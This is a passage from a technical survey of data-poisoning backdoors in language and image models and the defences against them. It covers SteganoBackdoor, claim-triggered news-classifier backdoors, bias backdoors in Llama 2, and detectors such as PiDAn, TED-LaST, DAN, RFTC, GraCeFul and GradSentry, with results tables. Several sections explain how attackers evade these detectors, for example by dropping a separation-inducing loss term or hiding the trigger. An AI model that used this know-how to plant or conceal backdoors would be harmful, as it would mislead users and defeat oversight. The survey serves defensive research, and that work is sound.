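*TED-LaST*, a 2025 study of defences described at the end of this section, found that the loss in ASR and clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. It compared combinations of hiding methods with a plain patch. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 99.8% to between 70% and 84%, and clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to between 79% and 83%. On traffic signs, every combination kept an ASR of 100% and clean accuracy rose slightly. But the hiding was also less effective there, because TED, an older detector, still had an F1 score of at least 95% against these combinations, although they defeated STRIP almost completely.

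The trade-off therefore exists but is not strict. It limited the blended attack on CIFAR-10, but the patch attack evaded four filters with a loss of 2.4 points.

### A text attack whose poison contains no trigger

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) provides more recent evidence on text. Its trigger is a name or an ordinary phrase, such as "James Bond", that never appears in the poisoned samples, so a search of the data for it would find nothing. The samples are fluent sentences whose particular combination of words trains the model to connect the missing trigger with the target label.

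The experiments covered 18 models with up to 14 billion parameters and compared the attack with one that puts the name in the poisoned samples. Each attack used 50 poisoned samples, less than 0.1% of the larger version of SST-2. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after five defences had filtered the data.

| Model and dataset | Name in the poison, before and after | Name absent, before and after |
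|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 97.3%, 14.6% | 93.5%, 88.1% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 94.3%, 42.1% | 90.5%, 68.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SST-2 | 97.2%, 5.6% | 87.2%, 71.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, OLID | over 99%, 9.5% | 95.3%, 95.2% |

In these four cases, hiding the trigger lowered ASR by about 4 to 10 points. The test also favoured the defender, because it permanently removed every sample that any of the five defences flagged and didn't penalise false alarms on clean text.

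Xue and colleagues describe their attack as evading "representation-based" defences, but none of the five defences clusters embeddings, looks for a dominant direction or measures distance from clean text. The five are ONION; STRIP; IMBERT, which measures how sensitive the model's loss is to the words of a sample; SCPD, which checks whether rewording a text changes the prediction; and maxEntropy, which looks for predictions that stay unusually stable. These results therefore don't show whether the attack would evade CUBE, SEEP or DAN.

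The attack keeps the vectors of single words away from those of the trigger, but this does not necessarily keep the embedding of a whole text among clean ones. The samples might still form a group in BERT's later layers, or they might scatter because each uses different words. Claim triggers, which DAN weakened, are a more direct test on text.

A filter that checks labels with an independent model, as PKAD does, might also catch some of the poisoned samples, because each begins as a text that clearly contradicts its label. The paper's one finished example is a complaint about micromanagement, in an attack whose target label is "positive". In a small audit, only two of six doctoral students found that sentence among 99 clean ones, but they couldn't see the labels, which would have been a useful clue.

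The attacker also has to know the target model's tokenizer. Poison built for RoBERTa's tokenizer had an ASR of 93.5% on RoBERTa and 5.5% on BERT. Poison built for Qwen1.5 had an ASR of 97.2% on a larger model of the same family, but only 7.9% on Llama 3.2. A defender who trains a model with a tokenizer the attacker didn't expect would probably disable the attack without finding any poisoned samples. However, inspecting the data with a model whose tokenizer isn't the one the attacker targeted would probably show no sign of the backdoor.

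The trade-off here differs from the one in the image studies. The attack stays mostly reliable, but the attacker needs more information and a separate optimisation for every poisoned sample. The attack doesn't necessarily need more poisoned samples. To reach an ASR of 99% with RoBERTa on SST-2, Xue and colleagues needed 80, while the synonym attack LWS needed 6,750.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

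Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that detecting any backdoor is an ill-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is then just another feature of the data.

Suppose a training set contains 200 reviews that mention a certain director, all of them positive. Critics may love the director's films, or an attacker may have supplied the reviews so that the model will classify any text with the director's name as positive. The two datasets could be identical word for word, and training on them would produce the same model. A detector that uses only the data must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

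The paper's examples come from images. The researchers pasted hats onto photographs of cats without changing the correct labels, and the trained model then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They also found a trigger in unaltered data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture showed. Earlier work had found that antlers similarly trigger the label "deer" on CIFAR-10.

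Each family of defences therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to break:

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| poisoned samples sit apart in embedding space | attacks that reduce the separation |
| the trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | a natural-looking object such as a hat |
| poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean data | clean-label poison |
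| common features are enough to classify the clean data well | datasets in which rare features matter |

The argument rules out a detector that works for every dataset and every attack. A detector could still work under stated conditions, and a defender may have information beyond the data, such as who supplied each text.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature when exactly k training samples contain it, where a higher output means more confidence in the given label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such sample:

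$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned samples. If the output rises from 0 to 90 as the number of poisoned samples goes from 0 to 100, the average strength is 0.9 per sample. The assumption is appealing because an attacker can't easily give up this strength without losing the backdoor. Any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger.

Their filter estimates how much each training sample affects the model's output on every other one, then looks for a set of samples that strongly support each other. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Without a defence, the models classified 11% to 76% of triggered images correctly. After filtering, they classified 83% to 85% correctly in all eight tests, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Activation clustering made almost no difference in the four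 dirty-label tests.

The method takes far too much compute for routine use, since the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each experiment. The assumption also failed once, against a crude attack that used a lot of poison. The estimates came from models trained on random halves of the data, and these models learned the trigger fully from half of the poison. One more poisoned sample made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller subsets solved the problem.

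This method may have more difficulty detecting attacks that use different triggers in training and in use. It measures strength on the training samples, so a weakened trigger could look ordinary there even if the full trigger works well later. In *SteganoBackdoor*, the poisoned samples don't contain the trigger at all. The eight tests included neither type of attack.

### PiDAn: looking beyond the main directions

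Other researchers kept the idea of separation but looked for it in a subtler form. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, assume that clean and poisoned embeddings vary along different sets of directions even when the two groups overlap. Unlike spectral signatures, PiDAn discards the main directions of variance, which mostly describe the clean samples, and examines what remains:

$$\max_{\lVert a\rVert=1}\;a^{\top}X^{\top}(I-PP^{\top})X\,a$$

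X holds the centred embeddings, one column per sample, and P holds the main directions of the class. The vector a gives each sample a weight. Poisoned samples tend to get larger weights than samples that the main directions describe well, because little of the latter remains once those directions are removed. In the earlier example where reviews varied more by topic than by backdoor, if P contained only the topic direction, removing it would make the backdoor direction easier to detect.

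The defender then tests whether two bell curves fit the weights of a class much better than one. If they do, k-means splits the weights into two groups, and the defender removes the smaller group. PiDAn also needs some clean samples to centre the embeddings.

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks on traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. One was the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues, which had defeated spectral signatures for most pairs of classes.

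| Filter | Poison caught, ImageNet | Clean samples flagged, ImageNet | Poison caught, signs | Clean samples flagged, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiDAn | 95–97% | 3–4% | 98–99% | 12–13% |
| Activation clustering | 75–80% | 7–12% | 71–83% | 13–17% |
| SCAn | 65–66% | 33–35% | 33–35% | 52% |

These tests used a lot of poison. On ImageNet, a third of each target class was poisoned (400 poisoned images and 800 clean ones). When the number of poisoned images was only 5% of the number of clean ones, PiDAn's score fell below its threshold and it missed the affected class. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacks also became less effective, but they still succeeded about 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on traffic signs, which could be enough for an attacker.

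They also tested PiDAn against the attack by Tan and Shokri. As they increased the penalty on separation, the model's accuracy fell to about 20%, and PiDAn still identified the poisoned class at every setting. A model with 20% accuracy would fail any ordinary check, so in this test a heavy penalty left the attacker without a usable model. The test is weaker evidence about moderate penalties, because identifying the class doesn't show how many of its poisoned samples the filter would remove.

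### TED-LaST: following an input through the layers

*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the group's earlier detector, TED. It checks live inputs and doesn't depend on clusters in a single layer. The defender keeps a set of clean reference samples, and at every layer the detector ranks them by distance from the new input. It then records the rank of the nearest sample from the class the model finally predicts.

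For a genuine picture of a dog, a dog will probably be near the top of the list at most layers, with positions such as 3, 2, 1 and 1. A triggered picture of a cat that the model calls a dog may start among the cats and move towards the dogs in later layers, with positions such as 30, 22, 9 and 1. Even if an attacker places the input among clean dogs in the last layer, the positions at earlier layers can still look unusual.

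TED compares each path with those of clean samples from all classes, which gives an attacker a wide range of normal paths to imitate. TED-LaST compares it only with those of clean samples from the predicted class, and gives more weight to layers where that class stands out clearly from the others.

The researchers tested both versions on the two hidden attacks by Qi and colleagues. The table gives F1 scores.

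| Detector | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended, signs | Patch, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 8.2% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| SCAn | caught nothing | caught nothing | 1.9% | 50.8% |
| TED | 69.4% | 79.3% | 95.4% | 60.1% |
| TED-LaST | 93.7% | 92.9% | 96.7% | 98.0% |

These scores and the reported precision imply that TED-LaST missed about 7% and 9% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and at most 3% on traffic signs. It wrongly flagged about 4% to 6% of clean inputs. Against the most elaborate combination of hiding methods on CIFAR-10, its F1 score fell to 87.9%, compared with 76.4% for TED.

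TED-LaST needs 200 clean, correctly labelled samples per class. For a two-class sentiment classifier that would be 400 reviews, which many defenders could collect, but Mo and colleagues tested the detector only on image networks. The attackers in their tests changed only the training data and didn't try to evade TED-LaST's own score. An attacker who controls training could try to penalise unusual paths through the layers, much as Tan and Shokri penalised separation in one layer.

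## Backdoors triggered by claims: the trade-off measured

In *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications*, Song, Kim and colleagues measured how well DAN, a defence that uses embeddings, detected a backdoor triggered by what a sentence asserts. They then measured how much attack success they lost by making the backdoor harder to detect. SteganoBackdoor's developers didn't test their attack against this kind of defence.

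### The user supplies the trigger

Most triggers require the attacker to alter the text that the model receives. A spammer can do this by adding an odd word to the spam, but someone who only publishes a model can't, because other people write the inputs.

A claim trigger avoids this problem. The attacker trains a news classifier that works normally except on texts that make one chosen claim, and uploads it to a public model-sharing site. Anyone who later submits a text containing that claim activates the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker does not have to alter the text.

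Song and colleagues define a claim as a statement about named entities that evidence or reasoning could confirm or refute. One of their examples is a headline that Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine was a success and had cured 72 people. The two claims in it are that Oxford created the vaccine and that it cured 72 people.

A claim can pick out a much narrower set of texts than a word can. In one example, four false news items all mention Donald Trump. Two say that Trump announced a coronavirus vaccine from Roche, one says that the United States is leaving the World Health Organization, and one says that Trump blamed pandas for the virus. A backdoor triggered by the word "Trump" made the classifier label all four items as real, while a backdoor triggered by the Roche claim affected only the first two.

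This precision helps the attacker stay hidden. When the trigger was the most common noun in the targeted texts, BERT's clean accuracy fell from 97.04% to 86.98%, a loss most users would notice. With a claim trigger, clean accuracy was 96.27%.

### Claim embeddings, and who uses DBSCAN

A claim embedding is a vector that represents one claim instead of the whole text. Song and colleagues computed these vectors with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. The vectors for "Oxford created the vaccine" and "The vaccine came from Oxford University" should therefore be close together. A text that makes two claims has two claim embeddings, so it can belong to two groups.

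Song and colleagues used DBSCAN in the attack, to group similar claims in the training data, and each group was a possible target. They set min_samples to 10 and chose the epsilon with the highest silhouette score. Two other clustering methods produced attacks that were at least as strong, so the attack didn't depend on a particular epsilon. DAN, the embedding defence they tested, forms no clusters and has no epsilon, so the results don't show how to choose one for detection.

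The main dataset contains 10,663 short texts about COVID-19, labelled real or fake. DBSCAN found 47 usable groups of claims from real news and 7 from fake news. Song and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, with a backdoor that reversed the label. Most of the backdoors therefore made the classifier reject real news rather than accept fake news.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss any one of them. The test set has about 2,100 texts, with only about five from each group on average. A BERT model with no backdoor already gets about 60 wrong, so five more errors would hardly stand out. A defender who sorted the errors by subject might notice that the model was wrong every time one claim came up.

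### Micro and macro ASR

Song and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) in two ways. Micro ASR is the share of all targeted test sentences whose label the backdoor changes. Macro ASR averages the rates for the two classes, so a class with few sentences counts as much as one with many.

Suppose an attack changes the label of 81 out of 90 real items and 5 out of 10 fake ones. The micro ASR is 86 out of 100, or 86%. The macro ASR is the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%. A large gap between the two means the attack works much better on one class than on the other.

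### What the defences caught

The table shows the results for BERT on the COVID-19 data. Each cell gives the micro ASR, then the macro ASR. The attack in the middle column uses the most common noun as its trigger.

| Defence | Common word | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.47%, 87.54% | 88.50%, 85.05% |
| RAP | 80.14%, 63.36% | 83.97%, 81.10% |
| STRIP | 85.37%, 71.95% | 87.11%, 84.27% |
| DAN | 83.62%, 61.05% | 32.75%, 38.21% |

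RAP and STRIP reduced the claim attack's success by only 2.66 points, averaged over both defences and both measures. DAN reduced it by about 51 points. When the trigger was a common word, DAN did little better than the other two.

With DAN in place, the claim attack's macro ASR is higher than its micro ASR, the reverse of the result with no defence. The attack must therefore have succeeded more often in the class with fewer test sentences. That class is probably fake news, so the micro ASR may understate how often false items were passed off as real despite DAN.

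Song and colleagues attribute the failure of RAP and STRIP to the implicit trigger. The assumptions behind the two defences suggest a more specific reason. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers that work in any text and survive when the defence replaces some of the other words. A claim depends on several words at once, so if STRIP replaces "Oxford" in one copy and "vaccine" in another, neither copy still makes the original claim. The classifier can then return to its normal behaviour, and its predictions vary much as they would for a clean text.

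RAP has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues argue that training a trigger to override any text also makes it very robust, so adding one word barely changes the model's confidence. Training a claim as the trigger covers only a small group of similar sentences, so it should produce less of this robustness. Song and colleagues left out ONION, which deletes odd words, because the attacker inserts none.

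DAN is applied to the unaltered text, so it doesn't depend on the trigger surviving any change. The attacker's training had also moved texts with the target claim into a separate region of the embedding space.

Deciding what to do with a flagged text is harder here than with an inserted trigger. The person who sent it is probably innocent, and the text may be an accurate news report. If the service rejects the text, it suppresses the same claim that the attacker wanted to suppress. Passing the text to another model or to a person would be safer.

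### How α changes the embeddings

Much of the separation that DAN found came from a choice the attackers made during training. The model had two tasks: to classify the news, and to predict whether a text contained the target claim. The training objective was

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,\,y,\,b)} L\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big)+\alpha\,L\big(g(x;\theta),\,b\big)$$

Here f predicts the news label y, which is the attacker's label if the text contains the claim. The second output, g, predicts b, which is 1 for texts with the claim and 0 for all others. The weight α on the second task was 1 in the main tests, so both tasks counted equally.

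The attacker removes g before releasing the model, but g has already shaped the embeddings. To predict b well, the network has to place triggered texts where a simple boundary can separate them from the rest. This separation makes the backdoor more reliable, but it also makes the triggered texts easier to detect with DAN.

Song and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smaller values of α, down to 0, which removes the second task. With α = 0 and no defence, the attack on BERT still had a micro ASR of 86.41% and a macro ASR of 79.63%. The next table averages the two measures and includes GPT-2, an older model that reads text from left to right.

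| Model | α | ASR, no defence | ASR with DAN | Points removed by DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 86.8% | 35.5% | 51.3 |
| BERT | 0 | 83.0% | 64.6% | 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 88.6% | 63.1% | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 85.2% | 70.8% | 14.4 |

On BERT, dropping the second task (α = 0) lowers ASR by about 4 points when there is no defence and raises it by about 29 points when the user runs DAN. At these rates, dropping the task gives the attacker a higher average ASR if more than about 11% of users run DAN.

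Song and colleagues report that at α = 0, DAN still reduces the ASR by 18.40 points, from 83.0% to 64.6%. The evasion itself lowers the ASR by 4 points when there is no defence.

### A fairer estimate of DAN's effect

The result at α = 1 overstates how well DAN would work against a careful attacker, because the training objective rewarded separation. Setting α = 0 removes that reward but doesn't penalize the distance that remains. The 18-point reduction is therefore a better estimate of DAN's effect on a claim backdoor. Adding a distance penalty could make the reduction smaller, but Song and colleagues didn't try this. When Chen and colleagues added such a penalty to other attacks, it did little to help them evade DAN, but those backdoors were much easier to detect to begin with.

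Some of the remaining 18 points may come from an earlier stage of training. Before planting the backdoor, Song and colleagues trained the model to place texts with similar claims close together and texts with different claims further apart. The model still goes through this stage when α is 0. Leaving the stage out, with α at 1, lowered the average ASR on BERT by about 9 points with no defence, more than twice the drop from setting α to 0. They didn't test DAN against the version without this stage, so it is unclear how much the stage affects detection.

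DAN was weaker on GPT-2 at both settings. It left a micro ASR of 58.19% and a macro ASR of 68.06% with α = 1, and 70.73% and 70.84% with α = 0. Song and colleagues point out that DAN's developers built it around BERT's CLS vector, while their own GPT-2 classifier uses the vector of an end-of-text marker. DAN also did badly in the later retests on LLaMA and Qwen, which have no CLS vector either. With DAN in place, the attacker gains less from α = 0 on GPT-2, about 8 points, mainly because DAN already caught less at α = 1.

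### How far the results apply

The tests with DAN used only the COVID-19 data and two models with a little over 100 million parameters each. The attack itself worked more widely, with micro and macro ASR between 82% and 89% on undefended BERT for tweets labelled for misinformation, US senators' tweets labelled by party, and AG News. It is unknown how much DAN would lower those rates.

The results also depend on DAN's threshold, which Song and colleagues set so that clean accuracy could fall by 3%. A stricter threshold could change the results a lot at α = 0, because many triggered texts probably lie close to the threshold.

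The attack failed when Song and colleagues tried it on SST-2. The dataset's short film-review sentences rarely make checkable claims about named entities, so the clustering found no useful groups. The threat is greatest for classifiers that judge news, rumours or political statements.

The backdoor works best on texts close to the ones the attacker trained on. Across the target groups, the attack success rate (ASR) fell as the average distance between training and test sentences grew, with a correlation of −0.91. When the average cosine distance was below 0.4, the ASR averaged 95%. The same claim in unfamiliar wording is therefore less likely to activate the backdoor. This limits the attack, but a defender who tests a suspicious claim with only one or two rewordings could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

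### Topics and people as triggers

Later studies of meaning-based triggers have mostly used models that write text, and their results don't support a general rule that such triggers show up in embeddings. The clearest counterexample is the software-engineer backdoor that Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted in Gemma. Mahalanobis distance barely detected it, though it had an AUROC of 94.3% for a fixed tag on the same model. TED did better than Mahalanobis distance on the biography trigger, with an AUROC of 76.1%, but would still miss many triggered inputs at any reasonable false alarm rate.

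The contrast with DAN's result at α = 1 probably has two causes. Song and colleagues trained their model to recognise the triggered texts as a separate class. The claims were also specific, while the biography trigger covered a whole profession and many different descriptions of it. The embeddings of such varied prompts are less likely to form a group apart from those of clean prompts.

Broad triggers can still produce strong backdoors. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compared topic triggers with token triggers in Llama 2 models. The attacker wanted the model to write negatively about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden, and another language model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. Answers from the model without a backdoor scored 0.13, compared with averages of about 0.20 for token triggers and about 0.30 for topic triggers.

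Most of that difference comes from one attack, which scored 0.37 or 0.48 depending on how the attacker built the training answers. GPT-4 wrote those answers, while the other attacks used text from the weaker Llama model. A topic attack that fine-tuned Llama on its own answers scored 0.21, about the same as the token triggers. The quality of the poisoned answers may therefore matter more than the type of trigger.

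Das and colleagues also tested two ways of removing the backdoors. One fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal states change more consistently between layers, and the other replaces suspicious words with those of a trusted model as the suspect model writes its answer. Both weakened the backdoors, but each either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of extra computing.

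### Checking the model when inputs look normal

If triggered inputs look normal, the defender can examine the model itself. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In their tests, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. In one group of models, the trigger is a famous person, and any prompt about that person leads to a negative answer without needing a special word.

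The simplest method was the most successful. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the true trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that searched for the trigger by optimisation never found it, and instead found general-purpose strings that broke the model's safety training.

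The ranking test had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues included the actual trigger in the list. A defender could do something similar for famous people by testing a long list of names. Claims are much harder to list because each one combines several entities and a relation between them. No method in the study reliably exposed every backdoor.

Another approach compares the suspect model with others. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) proposes that an authority train a small pool of clean and poisoned classifiers on trusted equipment, then use them to decide how far a suspect model can differ from a clean one before it counts as backdoored. This requires the clean training data and the exact training procedure, which someone who downloads a news classifier from a stranger usually doesn't have.

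The original model the attacker started from is often easier to obtain. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, two of them with no trigger string. One made the model mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music, and the other made it negative about Elon Musk. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones, finds the main directions of change and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. A word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real auditor would have to recognise it among many unrelated ones.

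Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested two kinds of evasion. Training the model to behave like the original on clean prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations, but barely affected weight comparison. Rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change what it computes, hid the backdoor from weight comparison but not from the other methods. A defender who runs both kinds of check should therefore catch an attacker who uses only one of these evasions.

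The comparison of weights may reveal less about a backdoor triggered by a claim, like the one in the news classifier, because it finds words that the backdoor makes the model more likely to generate, and a classifier doesn't generate text.

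## Detection when the model writes text and there are no class labels

Most filters for training data group the samples by label and look for poisoned samples within each class. This doesn't work for chatbot training data, which pairs prompts with free-text responses and has no class labels.

If the defender clusters all the samples together instead, the clean samples form several clusters of their own, because instruction data cover recipes, code, translation and many other tasks. The poisoned samples are then only one cluster among many. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows a plot of Llama 2's embeddings of a question-answering dataset, with two distant groups of clean samples and two of poisoned ones. A filter like CUBE, which keeps only one cluster, discards many clean samples in such cases.

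STRIP and RAP have a related problem because they measure how the probability of a label changes, while a text generator produces a new set of probabilities for every token.

Text generation also gives the defender a new clue, because a backdoored chatbot may write a sentence that hardly any normal response contains. The defender can look for that sentence without knowing the trigger. A backdoored classifier doesn't provide this clue because it outputs an ordinary label such as "positive".

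### Clustering the responses

In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different Chen group) used this clue in a filter called RFTC. It examines the words of the responses and needs no embeddings from the model under attack.

The defender runs every prompt through a small reference model that can already do the task. For translation, this model had 78 million parameters. The defender splits each training response into sentences and calculates what percentage of each sentence's word pairs also occur in the reference model's answer. The lowest percentage is the sample's score, and the defender treats any sample that scores below 10% as suspicious.

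Suppose the reference translation is "The meeting opened at ten" and the training response is "The meeting opened at ten. Get out of my way!" The first sentence scores 100 and the second scores 0, so the sample is suspicious. If the response were not split into sentences, a short insertion in a long response would barely change the score.

Many clean samples also fail this test, because a small model often translates differently from a person. The second stage therefore turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in that response and the fewer other responses contain it. K-means clusters these vectors, with up to ten clusters. For each cluster C, the defender computes the average distance to the cluster's mean μ:

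$$\bar d_C=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\lVert v_i-\mu_C\rVert$$

Poisoned responses share a sentence, so they lie close together, while clean ones have little in common. The defender keeps the cluster whose responses are farthest apart on average and removes the others.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC with Llama 2 on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections and a syntax pattern. In the main tests, RFTC caught at least about 96% of the poisoned samples, removed almost no clean ones and cut the attack success rate to zero every time.

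Cleaning only the prompts worked much less well. In one test, translating every prompt into another language and back removed 98.7% of the triggers, but the ASR fell only from 91.0% to 72.4%. The malicious responses were still in the data, and the model may have learned to connect them with something else in the rewritten prompts.

The next table shows why RFTC needs its first stage. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, then the share of clean samples wrongly removed. The word and combination attacks each used three triggers, and p is apparently the poisoning rate for each trigger.

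| Trigger | p | Clustering alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| words | 1% | 99.7%, 23.2% | 65.4%, 0% |
| words | 2% | 65.9%, 0% | 97.8%, 0% |
| words | 5% | 97.8%, 0% | 97.4%, 0% |
| combinations | 1% | 67.8%, 23.5% | 98.7%, 0% |
| combinations | 2% | 33.1%, 0% | 98.7%, 0% |
| combinations | 5% | 97.8%, 0% | 97.3%, 0% |

The first stage removes most of the clean samples before clustering, so poisoned samples make up a larger share of the rest. It also saves memory, since a machine with 256 GB couldn't cluster the whole of the larger translation dataset at once. But the results don't quite support the claim that low poisoning rates don't affect RFTC. Several of the poor results are close to one third or two thirds, so the clustering probably missed all the samples for one or two of the three triggers.

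On data with no poison, RFTC removed 0.04% and 4.7% of the two translation datasets and 9.4% of the question-answering one. The bigger limitation is that every poisoned response in the tests contained one of a few fixed sentences, which a simple count of repeated sentences might also have found. Chen and colleagues point out that the first stage suits tasks with a narrow range of right answers. Two good replies to an open-ended request such as "Write me a poem" may share no word pairs.

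### Clustering gradients

GraCeFul, a filter by Wu and colleagues, clusters gradients instead of embeddings. A sample's gradient is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make the sample's response less likely. The defender can compute it without training on the suspect data, which saves a lot of time with a large model.

For each sample, the defender computes the gradient of the output layer, the last set of weights before the model outputs a token. In Llama 2, the gradient is a grid with 32,000 rows (one per vocabulary token) and 4,096 columns. A discrete cosine transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, and the defender keeps only the lowest-frequency eighth in each direction, about two million numbers. Principal component analysis compresses these to 32. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, then divides the samples into two clusters,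 and the defender discards the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier work found that, at low frequencies, models learn a backdoor faster than a normal task. It isn't obvious what a low frequency means here, since the rows are just in the order of the tokenizer's numbering.

They tested three attacks on each of four question-answering datasets at p = 0.1. GraCeFul cut the ASR to zero in all 12 tests. On three datasets it removed at least 98% of the poison and almost no clean samples. CUBE removed all the poison but also many clean samples, as it did in the later tests by Zhao and colleagues. On WebQA, this lowered CUBE's clean accuracy by about 8 to 9 points, compared with less than 2 for GraCeFul.

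GraCeFul missed 11% to 13% of the poisoned samples on WebQA. These percentages are consistent with a total of 340 poisoned samples, so about 40 remained, apparently too few to plant the backdoor.

The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of clustering algorithm. K-means worked as well as hierarchical clustering, but clustering gradients from the first attention layer still left an attack success rate of 60% to 99%.

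Chen and colleagues retested GraCeFul on their own attacks, with much worse results:

| Dataset and trigger | Poison caught | Clean samples removed | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT translation, words | 49.3% | 2.3% | 78.8% |
| IWSLT translation, combinations | 34.0% | 4.0% | 87.4% |
| IWSLT translation, syntax | 97.6% | 3.8% | 0% |
| WMT translation, words | 83.8% | 4.3% | 61.6% |
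| WMT translation, combinations | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |
| WMT translation, syntax | 99.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| CoQA questions, words | 100% | 20.0% | 0% |
| CoQA questions, combinations | 66.7% | 21.1% | 42.4% |
| CoQA questions, syntax | 100% | 16.9% | 0% |

They blame GraCeFul's assumption that there is only one trigger. GraCeFul splits the data into two clusters, so when there are three groups of poisoned examples, one or two of the groups can end up in the clean cluster. Activation clustering has the same weakness, though GraCeFul uses better features.

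The mathematics of the output layer suggests another reason for caution. If the loss covers only the response, the gradient is

$$G=\sum_t (q_t-e_t)\,h_t^{\top}$$

Here h_t is the model's last hidden vector before token t of the response, q_t holds the model's predicted probability for each token in the vocabulary, and e_t is 1 for the actual token and 0 for the rest. An unexpected token therefore adds large numbers to its own row of the gradient. In the main tests, every poisoned response ended with the same sentence about clicking a link, so the poisoned gradients had large entries in the same rows. Much of the separation could come from that sentence. If so, GraCeFul would do worse against a backdoor whose responses vary.

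GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids the two-cluster assumption by scoring each gradient alone. It takes the 16 largest singular values of part of the grid and computes how evenly they are spread:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j\log w_j$$

w_j is the j-th singular value's share of their sum. H is close to 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and 1 if all 16 are equal. Poisoned samples tended to score higher, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because they teach the model two things at once, the normal answer and the attacker's addition. GradSentry caught all the poison in 16 tests. On WebQA, 54% to 58% of the samples it flagged were poisoned.

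This score may partly measure length. Each token in the response adds one direction to the sum for G, so a two-token answer can't span 16 directions, but the same answer with a malicious sentence added can. Answers in these datasets are often only a few words, and a long, clean chatbot reply might score as high as a poisoned one.

### Looking for empty neighbourhoods

CLIP trains one network on images and another on text, so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. It uses no class labels, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, or 300 in a dataset of three million. The earlier tests of clustering methods all used a larger share of poisoned data.

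Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that poisoned images have unusually empty surroundings in CLIP's embedding space. They measured this with local density scores, which compare how isolated a sample is with how isolated its neighbours are. The simplest is SLOF:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

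N_k(q) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of sample q, and d_k(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose k = 2, d_k(q) is 3, and d_k is 1 for one neighbour of q and 1.5 for the other. Dividing d_k(q) by each neighbour's value gives 3 and 2, and the score is their average, 2.5. A clean sample in an evenly filled region scores about 1 whether the region is dense or sparse, so the score avoids DBSCAN's problem with a single radius.

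A second score, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the local number of dimensions, because the same difference in distance means a much larger difference in density in more dimensions. If the data around both neighbours vary in four dimensions, the ratios become 81 and 16, and the score is 48.5.

Neither score needs labels, a preset number of clusters or an estimate of p, but the defender must still choose a threshold. Huang and colleagues report high accuracy for these scores, while some filters designed for labelled data failed. Checking about three million pairs took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips.

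With this search, Huang and colleagues also found an accidental backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03% of the data. The trigger pattern they recovered from these pictures had a high ASR, and the same backdoor was present in a popular open-source model.

In the full dataset, each cake picture would have hundreds of close neighbours, so its score would be about 1. The defender has to measure density within small random samples to find such a group. A sample of 1,000 pairs would usually contain one cake picture or none, and a single one could stand out.

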